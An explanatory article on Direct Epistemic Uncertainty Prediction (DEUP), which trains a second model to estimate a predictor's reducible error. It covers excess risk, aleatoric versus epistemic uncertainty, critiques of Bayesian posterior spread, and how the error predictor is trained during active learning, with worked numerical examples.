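# Direct epistemic uncertainty prediction: estimating a model's reducible error with a second model

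## What is a model's reducible error?

Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction (DEUP) is a machine-learning method for estimating a model's reducible error on a given input, which is the part of the error that better knowledge could remove. Salem Lahlou, Moksh Jain and six co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, proposed it in *DEUP* (2021). They train a second model to predict the first model's loss on an input, then subtract an estimate of the noise that no model could remove. They interpret the remainder as the first model's lack of knowledge about that input. Lahlou and Jain share first authorship, and nearly all of the group were at Mila, the Quebec AI institute in Montreal. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the final version in 2023.

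"Epistemic" comes from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. Its usual counterpart, "aleatoric", comes from the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) explains. According to *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), the distinction was first between two notions of probability, a stable frequency and a degree of belief, and only later between two parts of a model's uncertainty.

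*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty with two questions: will this coin land heads or tails, and does the Swahili word *kichwa* mean head or tail? Someone who knows no Swahili might answer fifty-fifty both times. Their uncertainty about the word is epistemic, meaning that it comes from their lack of knowledge and can in principle be reduced, in this case by looking in a dictionary. No book would help them predict the coin toss, so that uncertainty is aleatoric.

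### Loss, risk and noise

A loss is a number that scores a prediction against the actual outcome, with larger numbers for worse predictions. When the outcome is a quantity, a common choice is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. When the outcome is a class ("cat", "dog") and the model gives each class a probability, the usual choice is the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct class.

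The same input can lead to different outcomes, so a single loss is partly luck. The pointwise risk takes the luck out. Fix an input x, let the outcome Y vary as it does in the world, and average the loss of the predictor f:

R(f, x) = E[ loss(Y, f(x)) | X = x ]

Averaging this again over all inputs gives the overall risk, the kind of figure a test-set score approximates. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a patient wants to know how reliable a diagnostic test is in her own case, rather than on average over all patients. DEUP estimates reducible error for each input for the same reason.

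Some of the pointwise risk would remain even for a predictor that knew the true distribution of outcomes at x. The Bayes predictor, written f*, is that ideal: at every input it gives whichever answer has the lowest expected loss. (Despite the name, it involves no prior and no posterior.) Its leftover risk is the aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, A(x) = R(f*, x). Subtracting it leaves the excess risk, also known as the reducible error:

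ER(f, x) = R(f, x) − A(x)

Excess risk is never negative, since no predictor has a lower expected loss at x than f*.

In an example with squared loss, the outcome Y at some input has a true mean of 3 and a variance of 4, and the model predicts 5. The error Y − 5 equals (Y − 3) − 2. When we square this and average, the first term contributes the variance, 4, the second contributes 2² = 4, and the cross term vanishes because Y − 3 averages to zero. The risk is therefore 8. The Bayes predictor would predict 3 and have a risk of 4, so the noise is 4 and the model's excess risk is 4. A single outcome may well be 5, in which case the model's loss is zero and the Bayes predictor's is 4. Because one observed loss is a poor guide to the risk, DEUP's second model has to learn from many.

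Log loss follows the same pattern with different arithmetic. Let the true probabilities of two classes be 0.9 and 0.1, and let the model predict 0.6 and 0.4. Its risk is the cross-entropy between truth and prediction:

−0.9 ln 0.6 − 0.1 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.551

The unit is the nat, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The Bayes predictor reports 0.9 and 0.1, and its risk is the entropy of the truth:

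−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.325

The difference, about 0.226 nats, is the excess risk. For log loss, it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the predicted one. This divergence is not symmetric. If the truth were 0.6 and 0.4 and the model predicted 0.9 and 0.1, the excess risk would be about 0.311 nats, so in this pair the overconfident model has a larger excess risk than the underconfident one.

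Both cases are instances of a general identity for proper losses, which are losses that a forecaster minimises in expectation by reporting the truth. For every such loss, the risk equals a generalised entropy, which depends only on the truth, plus a divergence between the truth and the prediction. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) sets out this identity and notes that many researchers read the first term as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic.

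The size of the excess depends on the loss, so a claim that a model has "little reducible error" is incomplete unless the loss is specified. The classifier that predicts 0.6 and 0.4 has an excess of 0.226 nats under log loss. Under squared error on the first class's probability, its excess is 0.3 squared, or 0.09. If we only count wrong answers, the excess is zero, because the model and the Bayes predictor both pick the first class.

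### What counts as irreducible

Noise also depends on what the input x contains. Suppose the variance of 4 in the squared-loss example comes from an unrecorded switch that sets the outcome to 5 half the time and to 1 the other half. Without the switch in x, the best prediction is 3 and the noise is 4. With the switch in x, the Bayes predictor is always right and the noise is zero. A model that ignores the switch and still predicts 5 has a loss of 0 half the time and 16 the other half. Its average risk is still 8, but all of it is now excess risk.

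Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes that overlap when the data have one feature and separate cleanly when they have two. They add that a model with more features is harder to fit and needs more data, so epistemic uncertainty tends to rise as aleatoric uncertainty falls. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, likewise treats measuring extra features as a practical way to reduce nominally irreducible noise. Even the coin toss is random only to an observer who doesn't know the coin's physical state. "Irreducible" in the definition of A(x) therefore means only that more data with the same input features can't reduce A(x).

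*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds contradictions in the whole aleatoric-epistemic view and proposes a replacement. Excess risk is largely unaffected by this criticism, because it is a definite number once the inputs, the loss and the predictor are fixed. It is more debatable whether that number should be called "epistemic uncertainty".

The distinction matters when a learner can choose its own data. In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. In sequential model optimization, it repeatedly fits a model and chooses the next point to test, to find the maximum of an unknown function that takes a lot of time or resources to evaluate. Suppose two unlabelled inputs each have a risk of 8, and noise accounts for 4 of the 8 at the first input and all of it at the second. A learner that considers only risk has no reason to prefer either. But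 the model's prediction at the second input is already as good as possible, so a label there cannot improve it.

### Where the excess comes from

Lahlou and colleagues, following Hüllermeier and Waegeman, trace excess risk to two gaps between the trained model and the Bayes predictor.

One gap comes from the hypothesis space, the set of functions the learner searches, such as all straight lines or everything a given neural network can compute. If the Bayes predictor lies outside that set (misspecification), even the best function in the set falls short of it. Lahlou and colleagues call this gap model uncertainty. The remaining gap, which they call approximation uncertainty, is between the best function in the set and the one that training produced from a finite sample with finite computation. These terms can confuse readers who know statistical learning theory, where, as Alamri and colleagues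 explain, "approximation error" means the gap due to the hypothesis space and "estimation error" means the gap due to limited data.

A small example shows both gaps. Let the true mean of the outcome be x², with x spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let the learner fit straight lines under squared loss. The best line is flat, at a height of 1/3. At x = 0 the true mean is 0, so the best line has an excess risk of 1/9, about 0.11, and more data cannot lower it while the learner fits only straight lines. Suppose a line fitted to a dozen points passes through 0.5 at x = 0. Its excess risk there is 0.25, of which 0.11 comes from the restriction to lines and 0.14 from the sample. A different dozen points might have produced a line through 0.2, with an excess risk of 0.04, less than that of the best line. So although the excess risk is never negative, the part that comes from the sample can be negative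 at a single input. It cannot be negative on average over all inputs.

With neural networks the boundary between the two gaps is hard to draw. Lahlou and colleagues count finite computation under approximation uncertainty when they define the terms, but a few paragraphs later they describe a limited computational budget as a source of systematic bias, because it restricts which functions training can reach. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, use a finer list of five sources:

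- a hypothesis space that leaves out the truth;
- systematic bias from regularization (the penalties and constraints that keep a model from fitting its data too closely) and from finite data;
- the accident of which data set was drawn;
- the accident of random starting weights and data order;
- a mismatch between the training data and the data on which the model is used.

Excess risk combines everything that moved this particular trained model away from the Bayes predictor at x into a single number. A high score therefore doesn't show whether to collect more data or change the architecture, which is a drawback for someone trying to repair the model. But the combined number is what someone needs if they only want to know how far to trust the model. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) recommends the formulation for this second use because it describes the risk of one particular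 predictor, whereas related formulas average over many data sets or many candidate models.

### Spread as a measure of ignorance

Computing the excess risk exactly requires the true distribution of outcomes, which the learner does not have. Most methods therefore start from the range of models consistent with the learner's data.

The Bayesian version of this idea begins with a prior, which weights candidate models by how plausible each is before any data arrive. The learner then reweights each candidate by how probable it made the observed data to get the posterior distribution. Averaging the candidates' predictions by their posterior weights gives a single forecast, but it hides how much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which candidate is right. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show this with a coin of unknown bias. A learner who considers every bias equally likely forecasts heads with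 probability 1/2, and so does a learner who is certain that the coin is fair. Only the spread of the candidates around the average distinguishes the two learners.

A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model whose posterior ranges over whole functions, and a formula gives the variance of those functions at any input. No such formula exists for large neural networks, so practitioners approximate the variance. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task, which differ because of random starting weights and randomness in training. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off random units during training, and the Monte Carlo version also does this at prediction time, so repeated runs on the same input give different predictions. With both methods, users treat the disagreement among predictions at x as the score for epistemic uncertainty.

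For numerical outcomes, Jiménez and colleagues give the usual decomposition of total predictive variance into two terms. The average of the noise variances that the individual models predict estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of their mean predictions estimates epistemic uncertainty. For classes, the most common measure of epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged forecast minus the average entropy of the individual forecasts. If one model gives heads a probability of 1 and another gives tails a probability of 1, the averaged forecast is fifty-fifty, with an entropy of about 0.693 nats. Each individual forecast has zero entropy, so the epistemic estimate is also about 0.693 nats.

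Not everyone would accept that score. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes one school that equates epistemic uncertainty with disagreement and another that equates it with the number of models that remain possible. On the second view, a learner that has narrowed the possible models to two has almost no epistemic uncertainty left, even if the two disagree strongly. A third school asks how well the training data support the prediction.

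Excess risk differs from all three because it compares the forecast with the truth. If the coin always lands heads, the fifty-fifty forecast has an excess risk of 0.693 nats, which happens to match the disagreement score. If the coin is fair, the same forecast from the same two models has an excess risk of zero. This definition therefore counts a lucky guess as knowledge, though a second model trained on many inputs should average most such luck away.

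The variance of an ensemble's predictions can also be smaller than the excess risk, which is the more dangerous mismatch. At the input where the true mean is 3, five networks might predict 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6. Their average is 5 and their variance is 0.5, but the excess risk of the averaged prediction is 4. The variance is small because all five networks predict too high, and an error they share doesn't add to their spread.

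## Why not use the spread of a Bayesian posterior?

A Bayesian posterior can fail in the same way as those five networks, and Lahlou and colleagues base their case for DEUP on this failure. The candidate functions disagree at an input because the data have not ruled enough of them out. Their spread therefore tracks approximation uncertainty, which is the part of the excess risk due to limited data. If the Bayes predictor is not among the candidates, more data makes the posterior concentrate on the candidate with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. The spread shrinks towards zero, but the gap between that candidate and the Bayes predictor remains. For the straight lines fitted to x², the spread at x = 0 goes to zero while the excess risk there stays at 1/9.

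Lahlou and colleagues argue that misspecification is normal in machine learning. A neural network may be able to represent the truth but never learn it, because training stops early or because stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, favours some solutions over others. Some experimental evidence also supports the argument. According to *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026), Jiménez and colleagues retrained models on many data sets drawn from a known synthetic process and found that the uncertainty methods they tested captured only part of the variance among the trained models and none of their bias.

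### A Gaussian process with a gap in its data

Lahlou and colleagues illustrate the problem with a Gaussian process fitted to points in two intervals, [0, 0.5] and [1.5, 2]. Between the intervals, the true function lies well outside the band of one posterior standard deviation. They then fit a second Gaussian process to the same points plus five more. Its standard deviation is almost zero everywhere, which gives a learner no reason to explore the gap further, even though the first process had badly underestimated its uncertainty there.

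The formula for the band helps to explain this. For noiseless data, the posterior variance at x is

k(x, x) − k(x, X)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ k(x, X)

Here k is the covariance function, which fixes in advance how closely the function's values at two inputs move together. X is the set of training inputs, and Σ contains the values of k between them. The formula doesn't include the observed outcomes, so if k stays fixed, five outcomes far outside the band narrow it exactly as much as five outcomes in the middle. Re-estimating k from the data can widen the band after such unexpected outcomes, but only as far as the chosen family of covariance functions allows.

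Lahlou and colleagues also train an error predictor on held-out data to map the first process's variances to its actual errors. The resulting uncertainty in the gap is larger and more realistic. Here DEUP still uses the posterior variance as an input and learns how reliable it is. A Bayesian could fairly reply that the held-out outcomes are evidence too, and that a good model would have learned from them. Because the example was chosen to show the failure, it demonstrates that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

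### Older results on wrong models

Statisticians worried about bias from a wrong model long before deep learning. Lahlou and colleagues credit Box and Draper (1959) with finding that, when choosing where to take measurements in an experiment, this bias matters as much as variance, and possibly more.

The straight-line learner shows how bias can change the choice of where to measure. Suppose an experimenter can take twelve measurements of x², with a noise variance of 1, half at −a and half at a. The variance of the fitted line, averaged over the interval from −1 to 1, is 0.111 with a = 1 and 0.167 with a = 0.577, so an experimenter who considered only variance would measure at the ends. But measurements at the ends produce, on average, a flat line at height 1, whose average squared distance from x² is 0.533. The inner measurements produce, on average, a flat line at height 1/3, whose average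 squared distance is 0.089. Adding the variance and the squared distance gives an expected excess risk of 0.644 for measurements at the ends and 0.256 for the inner ones.

The second result that Lahlou and colleagues rely on concerns credible sets. A 95% credible set is a region that holds 95% of the posterior's weight. Its coverage is the share of repeated data sets for which the region contains the correct parameter. For a correct, smooth model with a fixed number of parameters, the Bernstein-von Mises theorem implies that coverage approaches 95% as data accumulate, as *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) explains. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved a version for misspecified models in 2012, but it does not guarantee that coverage approaches 95%.

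*Variational bagging* (2025) explains that when the model is misspecified, the width of the posterior no longer matches how much the estimate varies from one data set to another. Suppose a learner estimates a mean and assumes a noise variance of 1 when the true variance is 4. The posterior is half as wide as it should be, and the 95% credible interval contains the true mean only about 67% of the time. If the true variance is 0.25, the interval is twice as wide as it should be and almost always contains the true mean. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) notes that misspecified credible sets can be either overconfident or conservative, depending on the truth.

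Kleijn and van der Vaart's result supports a somewhat different criticism from the one about shared error. It shows that a misspecified posterior can also misjudge approximation uncertainty, the part that Lahlou and colleagues grant it can indicate. Under misspecification, the "correct parameter" in the theorem is the best one available in the model, and the theorem does not address how far that parameter is from the truth. In the example with the wrong noise variance, the posterior centres on the true mean and only its width is wrong.

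### What a correct posterior provides

When the model is right, posterior variance and excess risk agree on average. Let m_θ(x) be the mean outcome at x according to candidate θ, and let m̄(x) be the posterior average of these means, which is the best prediction under squared loss. If θ is the truth, the excess risk of predicting m̄(x) is (m̄(x) − m_θ(x))². The learner does not know θ, but if the prior and the likelihood are correct, the posterior gives the right probability for each candidate. Averaging over them gives

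E[(m̄(x) − m_θ(x))² | data] = Var[m_θ(x) | data]

since the average squared distance from the mean is the variance. Suppose one candidate has a mean of 0 and posterior probability 1/3, and another has a mean of 3 and probability 2/3. The posterior mean is 2. The excess risk is 4 if the first candidate is true and 1 if the second is, and the average, 4/3 + 2/3 = 2, is the posterior variance. A predictor that outputs some other value a has a higher expected excess risk, by (a − m̄(x))².

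Paplhám and colleagues note that the same holds for log loss, where the entropy-based disagreement score equals the excess risk averaged over the posterior. For a learner who considers every bias of a coin equally likely, the score is 0.193 nats. The excess risk of the learner's fifty-fifty forecast is zero if the coin is fair and 0.693 nats if it always lands heads, and the average over all possible biases is 0.193 nats.

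The realised excess risk in any single case can still differ from its posterior expectation, so Paplhám and colleagues treat the two separately. But if the model is correct, no estimate computed from the same data has a smaller expected squared error than the posterior expectation. An error predictor could therefore improve on it only by using extra data, which the posterior could also use. The realised excess risk and its posterior expectation can differ systematically only if the model is wrong or the posterior is poorly approximated.

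Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, develop the Bayesian counterpart of excess risk in general form. They imagine that nature draws the true model W from the prior and then draws the data from W. The minimum excess risk (MER) is the lowest expected loss that anyone could achieve from the data, minus the lowest that someone who knew W could achieve:

MER = R(Y | X, data) − R(Y | X, W)

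For squared loss, this equals the posterior variance of the mean, averaged over inputs, data sets and true models. It never increases as data accumulate. For log loss and a smooth model with d parameters, it is at most roughly d/(2n) when the number of examples, n, is large. With 10 parameters and 1,000 examples, that bound is roughly 0.005 nats.

Lahlou and colleagues cite the decline of minimum excess risk (MER) towards zero as a reason to treat excess risk as epistemic uncertainty. This support is weaker than it seems, because MER describes the best possible learner under a correct prior, while DEUP estimates the excess risk of one trained model that may be misspecified. Xu and Raginsky state that their setting has no approximation error (error due to the limits of the hypothesis space) unless the model family or the prior is wrong.

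Even with a correct prior, MER may not reach zero. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, 0 and 1. A hidden fair bit determines the outcome at input 1. Outcomes at input 0 are coin flips unrelated to the bit, and all the training data come from input 0. However much of this data the learner collects, its uncertainty about the outcome at input 1 stays at 0.693 nats, while a single label at input 1 would remove it. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on how the learner can acquire data.

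An exact posterior handles Young's case correctly because it keeps the forecast at fifty-fifty, but common approximations may not. Young proves that an ensemble's disagreement falls to zero when training over many data sets makes every network converge to the same ideal predictor, even though the true uncertainty stays positive. When the networks fit one data set exactly, their disagreement reflects the scale of the random starting weights. Some of the evidence against "Bayesian" uncertainty in deep learning is therefore evidence against ensembles, and a better approximation to the posterior would address it.

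A posterior also gives the covariance between predictions at different inputs, which a separate score for each input leaves out. Suppose the posterior variance of the mean is 4 at each of two inputs. If the covariance between the two means is 3.8, a noiseless label at one input cuts the variance at the other to 4 − 3.8²/4 = 0.39. If the covariance is zero, the variance stays at 4. The scores are the same in both cases, but in the first a learner would gain little from labelling the second input too. The covariance also affects the variance of the sum of the two means, which is 15.6 in the first case and 8 in the second.

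### When more data can reduce bias

Lahlou and colleagues call the whole excess risk epistemic, including the part due to bias, arguing that a learner can reduce all of it. They concede that some of the reduction must come from choosing a better hypothesis space. For neural networks, they make the stronger claim that new data can also reduce bias.

They base the claim on a learner's effective capacity (Arpit et al., 2017), the range of functions it can actually reach given its architecture, training procedure and data. Training a network often involves choices that depend on the data, such as using validation error to decide when to stop. New examples in a region of large bias can change those choices and bring the reachable functions closer to the Bayes predictor. A simpler example is a learner that picks the degree of a polynomial by validation error. From a few noisy measurements of x²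 it may pick a straight line, but with more data it will tend to pick a parabola, which removes the bias.

The claim fails for a learner that can only fit straight lines. Suppose this learner always requests labels where its excess risk is highest, and the outcomes have no noise. It starts from the flat line at 1/3, where the excess risk is 0.44 at the ends and 0.11 in the middle, so it labels the ends and the line rises. Once the line is above 1/2, the excess risk is highest in the middle, and labels there lower the line again. The line settles near 1/2, where the average excess risk is 0.117, compared with 0.089 for labels spread evenly. A posterior variance near zero would have been the better guide here, because it would have correctly indicated that more labels were not worth collecting.

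Bayesian learners can let their capacity grow too. Xu and Raginsky extend their analysis to a prior over several model families, such as lines and parabolas together, and find that the extra risk from not knowing the right family vanishes as the data identify it. This works only if one of the families contains the truth. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) also points out that enlarging the hypothesis space tends to raise a learner's epistemic uncertainty. Given the same dozen points, parabolas will usually differ from one another more than lines do, even when their average prediction is closer to x². Posterior spreads are therefore a poor basis for deciding which of two models to trust, whereas the models' excess risks can be compared directly.

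### Whether excess risk is uncertainty at all

Some critics reject the terms that both sides use. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Freddie Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities. "Aleatoric", for instance, has meant the entropy of the process that generates the training data, the entropy of the evaluation data, and the uncertainty a model would still have after infinite data. These quantities can differ, and the last depends on the model as well as the world.

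Bickford Smith and colleagues propose a replacement that starts from a decision and its loss. A model's uncertainty is the expected loss from acting on its forecast, assuming that forecast is correct. The reducible part is how much further data would lower that expected loss on average, and it has a definite value only once a researcher specifies the loss, the learning method and the policy for collecting data. In this scheme, excess risk is what they call a discrepancy, the extra loss from acting on the model's forecast instead of the true distribution. A discrepancy measures predictive performance, and they insist on keeping it separate from uncertainty.

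The two quantities can have opposite signs. Suppose a coin is fair but a model gives heads a probability of 0.99. The entropy of its forecast is 0.056 nats. As the model sees more tosses, its forecast moves to 0.5 and the entropy rises to 0.693 nats. The "reducible" uncertainty is therefore −0.637 nats, while the excess risk of the original forecast is 1.61 nats.

A defender of excess risk can stop calling it "uncertainty" and still use it. For someone deciding whether to rely on the model's forecast, 1.61 is useful and −0.637 would be misleading. Bickford Smith and colleagues themselves warn that a model's uncertainty alone doesn't reliably show whether to trust the model, and they call for checks against outside data. DEUP's training on observed errors is such a check. The defender can also answer Bengs and colleagues, who object that epistemic uncertainty has no "ground truth". Excess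 risk has one, at least where researchers can learn the true distribution of outcomes, for example by collecting many human labels for the same image.

The critics' point about data is harder to answer, because we can't tell from the size of an excess risk which data would reduce it. Paplhám and colleagues similarly argue that the best score for choosing which input to label in active learning is the expected fall in the retrained model's error over all inputs, whereas excess risk describes the error at one input.

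## How is the error predictor trained?

DEUP learns about excess risk from the losses of the main predictor on examples outside its training set. If data collection is over, the procedure is short. A practitioner fits the main predictor h on the training set, keeps some labelled examples aside, and computes the loss of h on each of them. The error predictor e then learns to predict this loss from the input x. Subtracting the noise estimate a(x) gives the score for epistemic uncertainty:

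u(x) = e(x) − a(x)

Lahlou and colleagues fit the error predictor with squared loss. At each input, the prediction that minimises the expected squared difference is the mean loss, which is the pointwise risk. Minimising the absolute difference would give the median loss instead. In the earlier example, the outcome has a true mean of 3 and a variance of 4, and the model predicts 5. If the noise is Gaussian, the mean loss is 8 but the median is about 4.4. Subtracting the noise variance of 4 from the median would give an excess risk of about 0.4, when the true value is 4.

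Learning the mean takes a lot of data. In the same example, individual losses have a standard deviation of about 9.8 around their mean of 8, so the average of 96 losses still has a standard error of 1. The training data rarely contain the same input twice, so the error predictor has to pool losses from inputs that it treats as similar. Lahlou and colleagues note that DEUP needs more out-of-sample data when the outcomes are noisy.

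### Why training losses understate the error

Losses on the training set are easier to obtain than losses on new data, but they are a poor target for the error predictor because the main predictor has already adjusted to those outcomes, including their noise. Suppose the true mean is a straight line, the noise variance is 1, and a learner fits a line to twelve points. The expected average squared error is 0.833 on the twelve training outcomes and 1.167 on fresh outcomes at the same inputs. Subtracting the noise variance gives a true excess risk of 0.167, but an error predictor trained on the training losses would put it at −0.167. A large neural network can fit every training outcome exactly, so that its training losses are all zero and the error predictor learns nothing from them. Lahlou and colleagues make the same objection to an earlier loss-prediction module by Yoo and Kweon (2019),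 which learns from in-sample errors.

Holding out examples to train the error predictor leaves the main predictor with less training data. In an experiment on how well pairs of cancer drugs work together, Lahlou and colleagues split the training set into halves and train one network with two outputs, a prediction and the estimated size of its error. An extra input bit marks which half an example comes from. Both halves train the error output, but only the first trains the prediction output, which therefore learns from half of the data.

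### Learning while the data set grows

An active learner wants to use every label for training, and its main predictor changes with each new label. Lahlou and colleagues solve the first problem by using each new example twice, in this order:

1. Fit the main predictor on the current training set.
2. Fit the error predictor on the losses recorded so far.
3. Choose the next input with the help of both models, and obtain its outcome.
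4. Record the main predictor's loss on this new example.
5. Add the example to the training set and return to step 1.

Because step 4 comes before step 5, the recorded loss is out-of-sample. The new example is also out-of-sample for every earlier version of the main predictor, so in principle it can supply one target per version. Suppose the learner starts with 4 examples and acquires 3 more. The fifth example gives a loss for the predictor trained on 4 examples. The sixth gives losses for the predictors trained on 4 and on 5, and the seventh gives losses for those trained on 4, 5 and 6. That makes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 input-loss pairs, and 50 acquisitions would make 1,275.

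In this full scheme, the learner must store every past version of the main predictor. Lahlou and colleagues therefore test each new example only on the latest version, which gives 3 pairs instead of 6, and 50 instead of 1,275. This discards a smaller fraction of the information than of the pairs, because the three losses on the seventh example all depend on the same observed outcome and so share its noise.

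### Stale targets and dataset-dependent features

The recorded losses go out of date when the main predictor changes. Suppose its first version misses the outcome at x = 2 by 3, so the learner records a squared loss of 9. The example then joins the training set, and the next version predicts that outcome almost exactly. An error predictor whose only input is x would still predict a loss near 9 there, which could lead the learner to sample there again unnecessarily.

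In the full scheme, the error predictor takes the whole training set as an input alongside x, so it can learn that the loss was 9 given the first training set. The practical version replaces the training set with a few numbers that describe how x relates to it. These are the dataset-dependent features, and Lahlou and colleagues consider four:

- the logarithm of an estimated density, which is high where training inputs lie close together;
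- the logarithm of the variance at x of an auxiliary model, such as a Gaussian process or an ensemble, fitted to the same training set;
- a bit that marks whether x is in the training set;
- the input x itself.

The learner stores the loss of 9 with the features from before the label arrived, which were low density and high variance. The error predictor learns from this pair that losses are large where data are sparse. After retraining, the density at x = 2 is higher and the variance is lower, so the predicted loss falls even though the old pair is still in the error dataset.

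The bit has an effect only if the error dataset also contains losses on training examples, since otherwise it is always zero. Lahlou and colleagues suggest adding such losses to teach the error predictor that uncertainty is low at training points. This is reasonable when outcomes are noiseless, but when they are noisy, a small training loss may only mean that the main predictor has memorised a noisy label.

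The choice of features varies from task to task. In the tests by Lahlou and colleagues, x alone was not enough. Adding x to the other features helped in some tasks but hurt in others, such as the ten-dimensional optimization task below, where the error predictor overfitted to x.

| Task | Main predictor | Error predictor | Inputs to the error predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the maximum of a one-dimensional function | Neural network | Gaussian process | x and the variance of a separate Gaussian process |
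| Finding the maximum of a ten-dimensional function | Gaussian process | Gaussian process | Log-variance of the main predictor |
| Balancing a pole on a cart (reinforcement learning) | Neural network | Neural network | Log-density |
| Classifying photographs | Deep image network | Smaller neural network | Log-density, variance and the bit |

These features solve the problem of stale targets only if the same feature values keep corresponding to the same loss. This condition fails when a learner switches from fitting straight lines to fitting parabolas as its data grow. The parabolas may have much smaller errors than the lines at the same density, but the error dataset still contains the losses recorded for the lines.

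### Filling the error dataset in advance

At the start of active learning, no losses have been recorded, and each new label may be expensive. Lahlou and colleagues therefore use a scheme based on cross-validation to fill the error dataset from the initial examples. They split these examples into K random parts of equal size, fit a temporary main predictor and its features on all parts but one, and record its losses on the part left out. They repeat this with new splits until the error dataset is a small multiple of the size of the initial training set.

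For the optimization tasks, the initial examples are split at random into two halves. The model is trained on one half while the other is left out, then the halves swap roles, and the whole procedure is repeated with a second random split. The paper reports four training pairs for every initial example, which makes 24 pairs from 6 examples. Each example is left out only twice, so the other two pairs per example presumably use in-sample losses.

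A temporary predictor trained on half the data is worse than the one the learner will use. For a correctly specified straight-line model with a noise variance of 1, the average excess risk at the training inputs is 0.333 with six points and 0.167 with twelve. The features partly correct for this, because the density and variance are also estimated from the smaller set.

The data split determines which errors the second model learns about. Lahlou and colleagues use CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and leave out whole classes instead of random images. They train five temporary networks on eight classes each and record each network's losses on its two missing classes. The networks output a separate probability for each class, so the correct output for an unfamiliar object is zero for every class, and the loss is well defined. This gives the error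 predictor examples of unfamiliar objects without any data from outside the collection.

They then train the final main predictor on all ten classes. The error predictor was trained only on losses recorded from five other networks, so its scores for this one are accurate only to the extent that density and variance are related to error in the same way for all six.

### Logarithmic targets

In both the optimization and the image experiments, Lahlou and colleagues train the error predictor on the logarithms of the errors, because the errors range over several orders of magnitude and a few very large losses would otherwise dominate the fit. Using logarithms also changes what the error predictor estimates. Suppose two inputs have the same features and losses of 0.01 and 1. Their mean loss is 0.505, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean, 0.1, which is never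 higher than the ordinary mean.

The difference between the geometric mean of the losses and the risk matters little for ranking inputs if the losses scatter by about the same factor everywhere, but it matters a great deal when noise is subtracted to estimate excess risk. For example, a perfect main predictor at an input with Gaussian noise of variance 4 has a risk of 4 and an excess risk of zero. The geometric mean of its losses is about 1.12, so subtracting the correct noise gives −2.88. The published experiments with log targets avoid this problem because the optimization tasks have no noise and the image experiment doesn't account for it. Combining log targets with a noise estimate would require correcting for the difference.

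### What it costs

Lahlou and colleagues say that training DEUP with density and variance features takes about as much computation as training an ensemble of five networks. In the image experiment, five temporary networks are each trained on eight of ten equally large classes, which takes about as much computation as four full training runs. Training the final network brings the total to five. The density and variance models also have to be fitted six times, so the comparison holds only if fitting them takes much less computation than training the main network. One complete run took 1.5 to 2 days on a V100, a data-centre graphics processor that NVIDIA introduced in 2017. The drug experiment, which used a single split, took about 0.01 days.

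At prediction time, DEUP runs the main predictor, the feature models and the error predictor, whereas the ensemble runs five full networks. If the main predictor is a Gaussian process, its variance requires no extra computation. In active learning, though, the learner has to refit or update all of these models as labels arrive. Lahlou and colleagues leave improving computational efficiency to future work.

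### DEUP as a recalibration of variance

In the ten-dimensional optimization task, as in the earlier Gaussian process example with a gap in its data, DEUP in effect recalibrates the main predictor's variance. This can correct a variance that is too small everywhere, which is useful when a learner must weigh uncertainty against predicted value. But it can't distinguish two inputs with the same variance. Suppose an ensemble has a variance of 0.5 at two inputs, with an excess risk of 4 at one and zero at the other. If such pairs are typical, the error predictor learns to predict 2 for both.

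If the learned relation is increasing, the recalibrated scores rank all inputs exactly as the variance did. A better ranking has to come from the other features, such as the density or x itself. Lahlou and colleagues criticise posterior variance as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but several of their results depend on a reasonable approximation to it. A fair test of DEUP therefore has to compare it with the same variance used directly.

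### Errors from where the learner looked

During active learning, the error dataset grows only at inputs that the acquisition rule selects. The rule usually selects inputs with a high uncertainty score, and in optimization also those with a high predicted value. If an input's score is too high, the learner samples it, records a small loss and corrects the score. But the learner may never sample an input whose score is too low. Losses at other inputs with similar features can still correct that score, as can the pre-filled losses, which come from random splits of the initial data.

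Selecting candidates by predicted value also inflates the recorded losses. Suppose ten candidates have the same true value and the same features, and the main predictor's errors on them are independent and Gaussian with a variance of 1. The candidate with the highest prediction has the largest overestimate. Its expected squared error is about 2.7, compared with 1 for a randomly chosen candidate.

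Whether this is a flaw depends on the use. The learner will select its next input in the same way, so 2.7 is the right expectation for that input. Lahlou and colleagues see an advantage in being able to train DEUP for the inputs an exploring learner will meet, which differ from most of its training data. But 2.7 is much too high for someone who wants to know how far to trust the main predictor on an ordinary input.

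### Modules for frozen networks

Many networks don't estimate their uncertainty, and retraining them takes a lot of compute. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 leave such a network unchanged, or frozen, and train an additional module to estimate its uncertainty. They resemble DEUP in this, but they train the module on different targets.

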